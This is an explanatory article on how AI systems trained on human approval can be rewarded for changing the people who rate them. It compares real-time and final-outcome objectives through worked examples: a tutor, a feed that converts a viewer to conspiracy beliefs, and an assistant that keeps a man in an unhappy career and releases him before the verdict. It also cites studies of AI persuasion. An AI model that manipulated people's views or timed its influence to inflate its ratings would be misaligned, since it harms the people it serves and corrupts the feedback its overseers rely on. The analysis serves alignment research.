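# Real-time and final-outcome evaluation of human preferences as reward signals for AI systems

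## Scoring an interaction when the person's judgement changes

An AI system that learns from a person's approval needs a score for each thing it does. Real-time evaluation scores each action by the person's judgement at that moment, while final evaluation scores every action by the person's judgement when the interaction ends. The two methods give the same scores if the person's judgement stays the same, but they can recommend opposite behaviour if it changes. This matters more when the system itself can cause the change, because it can then increase its reward by changing the person who approves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formulated this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, as part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people want.

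For example, a language learner might dislike her AI tutor's first lesson of grammar drills, mind the second less, and rather enjoy the third. She might be glad she took all three afterwards, when she can hold a conversation.

| | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Lesson 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating at the time | −2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Her rating at the end | +3 | +3 | +3 | 9 |

Suppose that giving no lessons would score 0 in both rows. A tutor that learns from the first row will cancel the course, and one that learns from the second will continue it. The lessons are the same in both rows, and the learner need not have made a mistake in either, since the drills were tedious and she is now glad she did them.

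People revise their judgements even within a fortnight and with no machine trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case had more considerations on both sides. Some participants seemed to simplify their rule by dropping factors they had used before. Other participants' changes looked random, as tiredness or the time of day might make them. Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those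 that come from fatigue, but a record of choices is not enough to tell them apart.

### One reward function for each state of mind

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and reward, has no room for a change of heart. It needs three terms. A reward function gives a number to each step of an interaction, standing for how much the person wants that step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

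$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting situation. A problem in this form is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

Methods that learn the reward function from people usually have this form too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behaviour and a program fits a reward function to their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the standard set-up, with one ground-truth reward function $r$ and a learned approximation to it. This set-up does not record when the person held the preferences that $r$ describes.

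Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the circumstances outside the person's judgement, such as how far the course has got and how well the learner speaks;
- a set of states of mind $\Theta$, each written $\theta$;
- a set of actions $A$ open to the system;
- a transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind together;
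- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each state of mind.

The transition rule accounts for influence by letting an action change both the circumstances and, possibly, the person in the same step. For example, a grammar drill teaches the learner some grammar and may also make them dislike drills less.

The family of reward functions defines a rating for every step under every state of mind, including states the person was not in at that step. The learner passes through four states of mind, from $\theta_0$ before the first lesson to $\theta_3$ after the last, so the three lessons have twelve ratings in total. The table above shows six of them. The model also defines the other six, such as the rating she would have given lesson 3 before she began, although nobody asked her for them.

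If one policy is best when judged from every state of mind the person could reach, a designer can aim for that policy. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. The person's judgements then conflict across states of mind, and the mathematics describes that conflict without settling it. Someone has to choose a function $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole trajectory $\xi$, meaning the full record of situations, actions and states of mind.

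Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the person's state of mind to the state, with a single reward function that takes it as an input, does not by itself settle how to score the interaction. If the reward at each step depends on the state of mind at that step, the designer has chosen real-time evaluation without arguing for it. If the function can weigh the person's selves at different times in any way, the choice is still open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has picked $U(\xi)$, an ordinary MDP can always reproduce it by storing the whole history in the state and giving zero reward until the end, then a reward of $U(\xi)$. A designer can therefore use a standard MDP with any of these choices, but still has to decide among them.

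### What goes into a state of mind

$\theta$, which Carroll and colleagues call the "cognitive state", covers more than preferences because people's ratings reflect more than preferences. They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output if it asked the person, as they are now, to evaluate every possible step. Such techniques generally assume that people know what they are choosing between, and that they choose better options more often, with a probability that depends in a fixed way on how much better the options are. When people don't meet these assumptions, the resulting error becomes part of the reward function. For example, a program watching a weak chess player may infer that the player wants to lose, and one watching someone eat a doughnut they had sworn off may infer a preference for doughnuts.

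The learner's +3 could therefore have several explanations. She may have come to like drills. She may dislike them as much as ever but have learned that they work, which is a change of belief. Or she may be in a good mood because the course is over. The technique that produced the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Carroll and colleagues concede that it is odd to call a mere change of belief a change in someone's reward function, and they would like beliefs to be modelled separately. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, do this in theory. Their model has one variable for the person's preferences and another for the person's beliefs about the world, and the system's actions can change both. But the system cannot observe either variable directly and must infer both from the same behaviour, feedback and language. Carroll and colleagues point out that modelling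 beliefs separately also requires the designer to decide whether to use the score the person gives a step or the score they would give it if all their beliefs were true. If the designer uses the score the person actually gives, the system may raise it by deceiving them.

### Three objectives

The real-time objective gives each step to the self who is there when the step begins:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

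For the learner, this score is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. The argument for scoring this way is that the present self has to live through the moment. Adding the scores assumes that a point given in one state of mind is worth the same as a point given in another.

The final-reward objective has the same sum with one change. The final state of mind, $\theta_H$, does all the rating:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

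Here the learner's total is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The usual defence of this method is that people refine their views over time, so the best judgement of a course of events is the one made after it. Kanwal and Tran similarly write that people may ultimately affirm actions that feel burdensome in the moment, as the drills do. In their model, however, the person's final preferences can rule out a trajectory if the person would clearly have preferred a readily available alternative, but the system does not try to maximise the person's final approval. Further constraints limit how far the system may shift the person's preferences and beliefs along the way.

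The end-state objective looks only at where things finish:

$$U_{\text{ES}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_H)$$

The end-state objective scores only the closing situation, as the person's final self judges it. The reward functions of a DR-MDP rate steps, so this objective needs a version that rates situations. If the learner values her new command of the language at +5, the end-state score is 5, however she feels about the drills. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which include the real-time and final-reward objectives but not the end-state objective. This section covers it because people often mean it when they speak of judging by the final outcome.

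The final-reward and end-state objectives both use the person's judgement at the end of the interaction, but the first applies it to every step and the second only to the end state. A second tutor might get the learner to the same fluency, and leave her in the same state of mind, by humiliating her whenever she makes a mistake. The end-state objective gives both tutors the same score, while the final-reward objective gives the second a lower score if the learner, looking back, minds how she was treated. An end-of-course questionnaire can easily blur this distinction. "Are you glad you took these lessons?" asks about the whole course, "How well do you speak now?" asks about the end state, and a five-star rating with no question could refer to either.

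*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a different distinction, between process and outcome reward models, which concerns whether to grade a language model's reasoning steps or only its answer. This section is about which of a person's changing judgements to use for grading.

Over $H$ steps a person has $H+1$ states of mind, and the last of them, $\theta_H$, comes after the last step. The real-time objective doesn't use $\theta_H$. The two objectives can therefore disagree even about a single-step interaction, because the real-time objective uses the person's judgement before the step and the final-outcome objective uses their judgement after it. The timing of actual ratings is less clear. A learner who taps a button at the end of a lesson has already been through the lesson, so it is debatable whether the tap belongs to $\theta_t$ or to $\theta_{t+1}$.

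The two sums also respond differently to the kind of noise that Keswani and colleagues found. Suppose a headache takes one point off every rating the learner gives that day. If it strikes during the second lesson, the real-time total falls by one. If it strikes on the day of the final verdict, all three lessons lose a point and the total falls from 9 to 6. Over a hundred steps, the same headache would lower the final total by a hundred points. Final evaluation benefits from any wisdom the person has at the end, but anything that distorts their judgement at that point affects the whole score.

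### The case where nobody has to choose

Suppose the learner's state of mind never changes, so that $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = \dots = \theta_H$. Then $R_{\theta_t}$ and $R_{\theta_H}$ are the same function at every step, and the real-time and final-reward objectives both equal the sum maximised in an ordinary MDP. If she rates the lessons −2, −1 and +1 at the time and gives them the same ratings at the end, both totals are −2. As Carroll and colleagues note, an ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one state of mind. Reward learning developed around this case, so its users never had to specify whose judgement they meant, or at what moment.

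The end-state objective differs from the other two even when the learner's judgement does not change. She can rate the three lessons at −2 in total and her fluency at +5, because the lessons and the fluency are different things. The end-state objective agrees with the other two only when the intermediate steps carry no reward of their own, as in a game where only winning counts.

A developer who ignores changes in a person's state of mind still ends up optimising some objective, and which one depends on when the ratings are collected. The training formula maximises the sum of $R$ without specifying the state of mind people were in when they gave the ratings behind $R$. Carroll and colleagues argue that ratings collected step by step make the system pursue something close to the real-time objective, while ratings collected in retrospect make it pursue something close to the final-reward objective.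 Their argument assumes that the situation contains enough information to work out the person's state of mind, that different people's minds change by the same rules, and that training covers the range of people the system will later meet. These are generous assumptions, and where they fail, the learned reward function blends many people's judgements at many moments. Carroll and colleagues see little reason to expect that an accidental blend would strike the right balance. Leaving the objective to accident can matter a great deal, because the best plan under one objective can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of the other.

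### Influence, and compared with what

A system can exploit changes in a person's judgement only if its actions affect how her state of mind develops. If the learner's liking for drills were going to grow on a fixed schedule, whatever the tutor did, the objectives could still differ on whether to teach her now, but neither would reward the tutor for changing her.

To say what counts as a difference, Carroll and colleagues bring in an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. The person's state of mind will follow some path even then, or rather a range of possible paths with a probability for each. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

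$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

As written, the path ends at $\theta_{H-1}$, but the final-reward objective takes its ratings from $\theta_H$. The path must therefore also include the state of mind $\theta_H$ to capture a change the system causes in the last step.

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best under it influences the person. If several policies tie for best and at least one of them does not affect the person's development, the objective creates no such incentive.

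Suppose that without the tutor the learner would have gone on disliking drills, and that the only choice is between the full course and no course. No course scores 0 under both objectives. Over three lessons, the course scores 9 under the final-reward objective. It also changes her view of drills, so this objective creates an influence incentive. Under the real-time objective the course scores −2, so there is no such incentive. Now suppose the course is longer and each lesson after the third earns the same +1 in the moment. The real-time total is 0 after five lessons and +1 after six. With a horizon of six lessons, the later rewards outweigh the early dislike, so the real-time objective also creates an incentive to change the learner.

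This definition of an incentive is broader than the everyday meaning and covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. The system ignores people's states of mind, but if its random behaviour happens to change how people develop, the objective counts as creating an influence incentive. Earlier definitions excluded such cases because they required that the system stand to gain from controlling the person's state of mind. The broader definition suits a reader who cares about what happens to the person, but it does not indicate whether anything in the system resembles an intention.

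The influence is not necessarily bad. The tutor influences the learner, and most people would call that teaching. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable in any system that people use for long, so they see the task as governing it.

The weak point of this definition is its baseline, "doing nothing". A tutor can do nothing by staying silent, but it is less clear what the learner would have done then. Under this definition, the tutor's lessons may not have influenced her at all if she would otherwise have joined an evening class and come round to drills there, but they influenced her a good deal if she would have given up. Inaction is harder to define for a service that has to show people something. Researchers studying how social media platforms amplify content have compared a platform's ranking with reverse chronological order, other ranking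 systems, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they still dispute which comparison is right. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat the default output of an upvote-based recommender as inaction, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They defend the baseline as a tool for theoretical analysis and advise particular caution about influence in settings where the baseline is especially hard to specify.

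## The conspiracy feed: when changing the viewer pays

Carroll and colleagues show how an objective can reward influence, using a model small enough to work out by hand. Bob watches a feed, and at each step the system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. His state of mind is either natural or influenced. One exposure moves him from natural to influenced, and one step of inaction moves him back. He starts out natural and would stay that way without the system, so the baseline is simple to define here, though it is hard to define for a real feed.

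Each Bob rates both actions:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants no conspiracy content even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants it even if he later stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers and defend them as plausible answers from a man with strong opinions about conspiracy theorists. They use the same four numbers in an example about a fitness coach whose influence many people would welcome.

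Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy content at each of three steps. Under the real-time objective, natural Bob rates the first exposure at −100, because the content has not yet influenced him when it begins. That exposure changes him, and influenced Bob rates the next two at 100 each, for a total of 100. Three steps of inaction would have totaled 30. Under the final-reward objective, influenced Bob rates all three exposures after the last one, for a total of 300. If the system does nothing, natural Bob does the rating at the end, and the total is 30.

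| Steps ($H$) | Real-time, constant influence | Real-time, inaction | Final-reward, constant influence | Final-reward, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The system can't do better by mixing the two actions. Under the real-time objective, each step it waits before the first exposure gains 10 but loses 100 later. Under the final-reward objective, waiting is even worse, because Bob, once influenced, objects to every earlier step of inaction. Nine steps of inaction followed by one exposure score −800.

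Under real-time evaluation over $H$ steps, constant influence earns a total reward of $100(H-2)$ and inaction earns $10H$. Influence earns more once $H$ exceeds about 2.2, so the shortest horizon that favors it is three steps. Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold in their main text. Two tables in their appendix imply a shorter one, but at two steps influence earns 0 and inaction earns 20.

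For constant influence, the final-reward total is 200 higher than the real-time total at every horizon, entirely because the first exposure counts as influenced Bob's +100 instead of natural Bob's −100. A system trained on the real-time objective therefore has to make up for Bob's objection before it gains anything by changing him, while under the final-reward objective the change removes the objection from the sum. Natural Bob would rate the ten exposures at −1,000 in total, far below either sum.

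A real-time system counts the objection only once, however, so over a long enough horizon the later rewards will outweigh any penalty. If natural Bob rated the exposure at −10,000 instead of −100, influencing him would start to yield more total reward at 113 steps. Someone who scrolls through fifty items a day would reach that point on the third day.

Carroll and colleagues argue that natural Bob would be voting strategically if he made his rating of the first exposure grow with the number of steps he would then spend as a conspiracy theorist. A larger rating might seem justified if he minds every one of those steps, but he would be choosing his number to outvote influenced Bob. Influenced Bob could then raise his own number to win the vote back, and neither would have a reason to stop. The ratings would no longer measure how strongly either of them prefers an outcome.

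### Whether a final verdict gives more licence

Carroll and colleagues expect the final-reward objective to be "even more of a carte blanche" for influence than the real-time one, because it ignores the ratings of earlier selves. This holds in Bob's example, where only the final-reward objective favours influence at horizons of one and two steps, and there is no horizon at which only the real-time objective does.

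It helps to replace the numbers with letters. Let influenced Bob give $a$ to each exposure, and let natural Bob give $b$ to each step of inaction and $-c$ to an exposure. As long as influenced Bob dislikes inaction, constant influence beats doing nothing under the final-reward objective when

$$a > b$$

and under the real-time objective when

$$(a-b)H > a + c.$$

For someone who objects beforehand, both conditions require the influenced self to be easier to please than the natural self. If natural Bob rated a quiet feed 10 and influenced Bob rated the content only 9, neither objective would reward changing him. If influenced Bob rated it 11, the final-reward objective would favour influence at once, and the real-time objective would favour it from 112 steps onward. The final-reward objective is more permissive here only because it has no waiting period, which matters a great deal for a short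 conversation but very little for a feed used for years.

The ordering can also reverse, as with clickbait, which people enjoy when they click and resent afterwards. A system that maximizes real-time reward over a short horizon would show it, while one that maximizes final reward would not.

Bob's numbers also produce a reversal if the influence wears off before the final rating. Suppose the feed has to stay blank for the last of the ten steps, which returns Bob to his natural self before he gives his final verdict. He rates nine exposures and one blank step at −890, against 100 for ten blank steps, so a system trained on his final verdict would do best to leave him alone. The real-time total for the same plan is 600, because influenced Bob enjoyed eight of the exposures, so influencing him still scores higher than leaving him alone under real-time evaluation.

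"Carte blanche" is therefore too strong as a general description. Final evaluation permits any influence that the last self approves of, so it matters when that self judges. A cooling-off period protects Bob because he recovers in one step, but it would not protect a person whose change lasts.

### A theorem about long horizons

For lasting changes, Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the real-time objective, their Theorem 1. It applies to a finite model with no randomness in which the person has exactly two possible states of mind, $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$. The person starts in $\theta_{\text{before}}$. The system can move them to $\theta_{\text{after}}$ only by taking a particular influence action in a situation it can reach, and nothing can move them back.

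The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $V_h(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the real-time total that a policy $\pi$ earns in its first $h$ steps when it starts from situation $s$ and state of mind $\theta$. The average reward per step is then

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{V_h(\pi, s, \theta)}{h}.$$

Let $s^{*}$ be the situation just after the influence action, and let $\Pi_{\text{no}}$ be the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$,

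$$\bar r(\pi, s^{*}, \theta_{\text{after}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{no}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{before}}) > \varepsilon.$$

If a changed person can yield more reward per step in the long run than the same person could ever yield unchanged, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. At those horizons, the system does best by changing the person.

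The proof constructs a plan that beats every policy in $\Pi_{\text{no}}$. The system takes the shortest route to the situation where influence is possible, changes the person, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The route and the influence action take a fixed number of steps. They may lose a lot of reward, but the loss is also fixed, so its effect on the average per step shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. In the long run, the plan's average reward per step is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than that of any policy that leaves the person alone. For each such policy there is a horizon beyond which the plan's total reward is higher, and beyond the largest of these horizons the plan beats them all.

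This last step of the argument requires a finite list of rival policies. A system that also considers how many steps remain has many more policies to choose from, but in a finite, deterministic model this can add only a bounded amount to the total, so the conclusion still holds.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his original state if the system does nothing. The same reasoning still applies to him, because the system can keep him influenced by never stopping, which earns it 100 per step rather than 10. Reversibility doesn't protect the viewer if the action that maintains the change also earns the reward.

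The theorem's condition doesn't include how strongly the person objects or whether the change is bad, so the theorem applies in the same way to the language tutor and Bob's feed.

The theorem doesn't cover influence whose rewards fade. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better plan only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another of their constructions, influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. A designer who finds no incentive for influence at one horizon therefore learns little about the next one.

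The example also leaves out chance, including the chance that a viewer leaves. Suppose four in five natural Bobs close the app for good after the first exposure and yield no reward afterwards. Constant influence then has an expected real-time total of $20H - 120$, which still overtakes inaction after 12 steps because the reward from the viewers who stay makes up for the loss of those who leave.

Discounting has a larger effect. Many training methods multiply the reward at each later step by another factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With Bob's numbers and an endless horizon, influencing him increases the total discounted reward only if $\gamma$ is above 0.55. With a lower $\gamma$, a system would never influence natural Bob, but it would also ignore most of the slow benefits that a tutor or a doctor provides.

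Short horizons have the same drawback and another. A real-time system that looks only one step ahead leaves people as it finds them. It won't convert natural Bob, but if Bob arrives already influenced, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, because he rates that content 100 and would rate a blank feed −100.

The alternative is to restrict influence directly. Kanwal and Tran propose capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in any single step and over the whole interaction, measured against a baseline policy. Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter rule, under which the system may maximise real-time reward only with policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would otherwise have been. Bob's conversion happens all at once, so any cap tight enough to prevent it leaves the system only inaction, as does the stricter rule. Either restriction would also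 stop the fitness coach.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Bob reverses his opinion after one exposure, which simplifies the arithmetic but is probably unrealistic. The best recent measurements of persuasion come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

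The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
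| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it. The AI's lead over them vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to messages of about 50 words and delays of about a minute and a half, like the debaters' own. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the shift, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

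In the fourth experiment, the AI and a group of professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

An average shift of about 13 points is much smaller than Bob's conversion, but some people changed their views much more than the average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite one experiment in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs and another in which it talked people out of them.

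Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. For the conversations included in this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

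This decay looks more like Bob's recovery than like the permanent change in Theorem 1. It also gives the cooling-off period some empirical support, since a person judging right after the conversation would be under nearly the full effect, and a person judging ten months later would not. The result may be different for a system that talks to the same person every day, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. They leave this question to future work.

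These experiments measure an AI's ability to persuade when researchers assign it a position and instruct it to use a strategy that had worked well in earlier studies. Whether a system has an incentive to influence people depends instead on what its training rewards. A model can be highly persuasive on request even if its training never favoured persuasion, and a system trained on an objective that favours changing people may be too weak to change them. Bob's feed needs both the ability to move him from natural to influenced and an incentive to do so, which comes from the reward of 100 that he gives at each step once influenced.

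A field experiment on a deployed feed comes closer to testing the incentive, but doesn't test it directly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X in 2023 to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving users in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to users continuing to follow conservative activist accounts they had started following under the algorithm. They detected no effect on partisanship.

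As in the persuasion experiments, part of the change outlasted its cause. But Theorem 1 assumes that the change is permanent, and seven weeks are too short to show that. The theorem also requires that changed users yield more reward in the long run than they would have otherwise. A rise in engagement over the same seven weeks doesn't establish this, because the algorithmic feed might have held people's attention equally well if their opinions had not changed.

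## The reluctant poet: each objective's best plan can be arbitrarily poor by the other's standard

Bob's feed turns him into someone who likes what it shows him. Carroll and colleagues also describe the opposite case, which they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though the life would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he finds the life unpleasant but stays in it because the assistant keeps encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues put his displeasure at −10 for each step he spends as an unhappy poet.

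Under the real-time objective, the best plan is to leave Derek alone. Under the final-reward objective, the best plan is to make him a poet, keep him one until the last step, and then stop, so that he recovers his old ambition before giving the final evaluation. Each plan does badly under the other objective, and there is no limit to how badly unless the ratings have a fixed range.

The original Derek is the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. By the time he wrote the book, he no longer had this desire, although he still thought poetry just as worthwhile. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to try to write poems now.

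Parfit argues against the view that a rational person does whatever will best fulfil all their desires over their whole life, no matter when they have them. On this view, Parfit has a strong reason to write poems he has no wish to write, because he wanted to be a poet for so many years. He thinks most people would find that hard to believe. A defender of the view could reply that desires stop counting once they are past, but would then have to explain why desires that have not yet begun should count as much as present ones. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for giving no weight to desires we no longer care about. The real-time objective gives such desires no weight, so once Derek has come to dislike being a poet, his former ambition adds nothing to the score of a step.

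Parfit lost interest in poetry but never came to dislike it. Carroll and colleagues added the aversion and the assistant. With the aversion, satisfying Derek's earlier self has a drawback at every step, which only one of the two objectives counts.

### Releasing Derek before the verdict

A simplified version of the example shows why the final-reward plan stops encouraging Derek at the last step. Suppose ambitious Derek gives a positive rating $p$ to each step he spends as a poet, averse Derek gives −10, and both give 0 to any other step. One step of encouragement makes him a poet who is averse to being one, starting at the next step, and one step without encouragement returns him to his former life and ambition.

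| Plan over $H$ steps | Steps spent as a poet | Who gives the final verdict | Real-time total | Final-reward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Ambitious Derek | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him at every step | $H-1$ | Averse Derek | $-10(H-1)$ | $-10(H-1)$ |
| Encourage him at every step but the last | $H-1$ | Ambitious Derek | $-10(H-1)$ | $p(H-1)$ |

Derek spends equally long as a poet under the second and third plans, because encouragement at the last step would take effect only after the count had ended. It would only leave averse Derek to give the verdict. If the system withholds it, ambitious Derek gives the verdict instead, and he approves of every step that averse Derek disliked. Over ten steps, the third plan scores $9p$ by the final verdict and −90 in real time, because Derek is averse during all nine steps as a poet but ambitious when he gives the final verdict.

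A blank last step protected Bob because his natural self condemned the exposures. Derek's return to his earlier self instead rewards the influence, because that self wanted the outcome. A cooling-off period therefore protects people only if the self they return to objects to what happened in between.

In this model the verdict comes at a fixed step, but a deployed assistant might be able to choose when to ask for a rating. If Derek's moods varied by themselves, the assistant could wait for an ambitious one instead of changing him back.

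Derek's last self has exactly the reward function he started with, so the usual defence of final evaluation, that people refine their views over time, does not apply to him. Parfit distinguishes losing a desire because we change our minds about what is worth wanting from losing it because our interest moves elsewhere. Only a change of mind could make a later judgement better than an earlier one, and even that can be a change for the worse. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

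A real Derek would probably remember being miserable. The model includes only two states of mind, so when Derek returns to his ambition, he rates the poet's life as if he had never tried it. If the experience left him in a third state of mind, still drawn to poetry but aware of what that life was like for him, he might rate those nine steps below zero. The final-reward objective would then favour leaving him alone too.

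The release also works only because Derek's ambition, like Parfit's, does not depend on his continuing to have it. Suppose he wanted to be a poet only for as long as he wanted it. Ambitious Derek would then assign zero reward to the steps he spent as a reluctant poet, and the plan would earn nothing. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express this condition, because a reward function depends on the circumstances and the system's action but not on the person's state of mind at the time. They acknowledge a related limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Derek could then want to be a poet and still object to becoming someone who hates his own work.

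### When the last step keeps moving

The plan with a release depends on knowing when the interaction will end. Carroll and colleagues also consider a system with no fixed endpoint. It plans $H$ steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan it finds, and then plans again from the new situation.

If this system looks more than one step ahead and maximises final reward, it encourages Derek at every step. Each plan ends with a release, but the system carries out only the first action, which is encouragement, and at the next step the planned release is as far away as before. Derek stays an averse poet, and if asked at any point, he would give −10 to every step he had spent as a poet. The system therefore does badly on final reward, which it is trying to maximise, as well as on real-time reward. If it looked only one step ahead, it would do nothing, and Derek would keep his ambition.

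The real-time objective can go wrong at the last step too. In Carroll and colleagues' model of clickbait, a misleading item earns a higher rating than ordinary news but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. Over a long enough fixed horizon, the best real-time plan is to show news at every step except the last and then show clickbait, because the disillusionment comes too late to affect the total. Replanning at every step prevents this, because a system that always plans at least two steps ahead always accounts for the disillusionment and so keeps showing news. However, the same replanning also cancels Derek's release.

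### Both directions in one model

Carroll and colleagues consider a different pair of objectives. They show that scoring every step by the person's initial self can produce a plan that is "arbitrarily bad" in real time, because there is no limit to how unhappy Derek might be while fulfilling his first ambition. When Derek gives the final verdict after the release, he has the same reward function he began with, so their argument also applies to the final-reward objective. If the −10 were −1,000, the best final-reward plan over ten steps would score −9,000 in real time.

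The converse also holds in the simplified model. The best real-time plan leaves Derek alone, and it falls short by $p(H-1)$ when judged by the final verdict. Raising $p$ can make this shortfall arbitrarily large. It doesn't change the best real-time plan, because Derek never holds his ambition and the job at the same time.

Both results depend on a release, but the following variation on Bob's feed does not need one. This variation does not appear in Carroll and colleagues' paper. The person moves between the natural and influenced states as Bob did, and $K$ and $M$ are positive numbers.

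| | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---|---|
| Natural self | 0 | $-M$ |
| Influenced self | 0 | $K$ |

Set $M = 2HK$, so that the natural self's objection to one step of influence is twice the total reward the influenced self could give over all $H$ steps.

Under the final-reward objective, if a plan ends with inaction, the natural self judges it and its total is at most 0. A plan that ends with influence earns $K$ for each step of influence. The best plan is therefore to influence the person at every step, for a total of $HK$, which is $HK$ more than doing nothing.

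In real time, the first step of influence always meets the natural self and costs $M$. At most $H-1$ steps remain, and each can earn at most $K$. Any plan that includes influence therefore scores no more than

$$-M + (H-1)K = -2HK + (H-1)K = -(H+1)K.$$

Doing nothing scores 0, so it is best in real time. Constant influence, the best plan by the final verdict, falls short by $(H+1)K$.

| $K$ (with $H = 10$) | $M$ | Final-reward total, constant influence | Real-time total, constant influence | Either total, inaction |
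|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 100 | −110 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | −11,000 | 0 |

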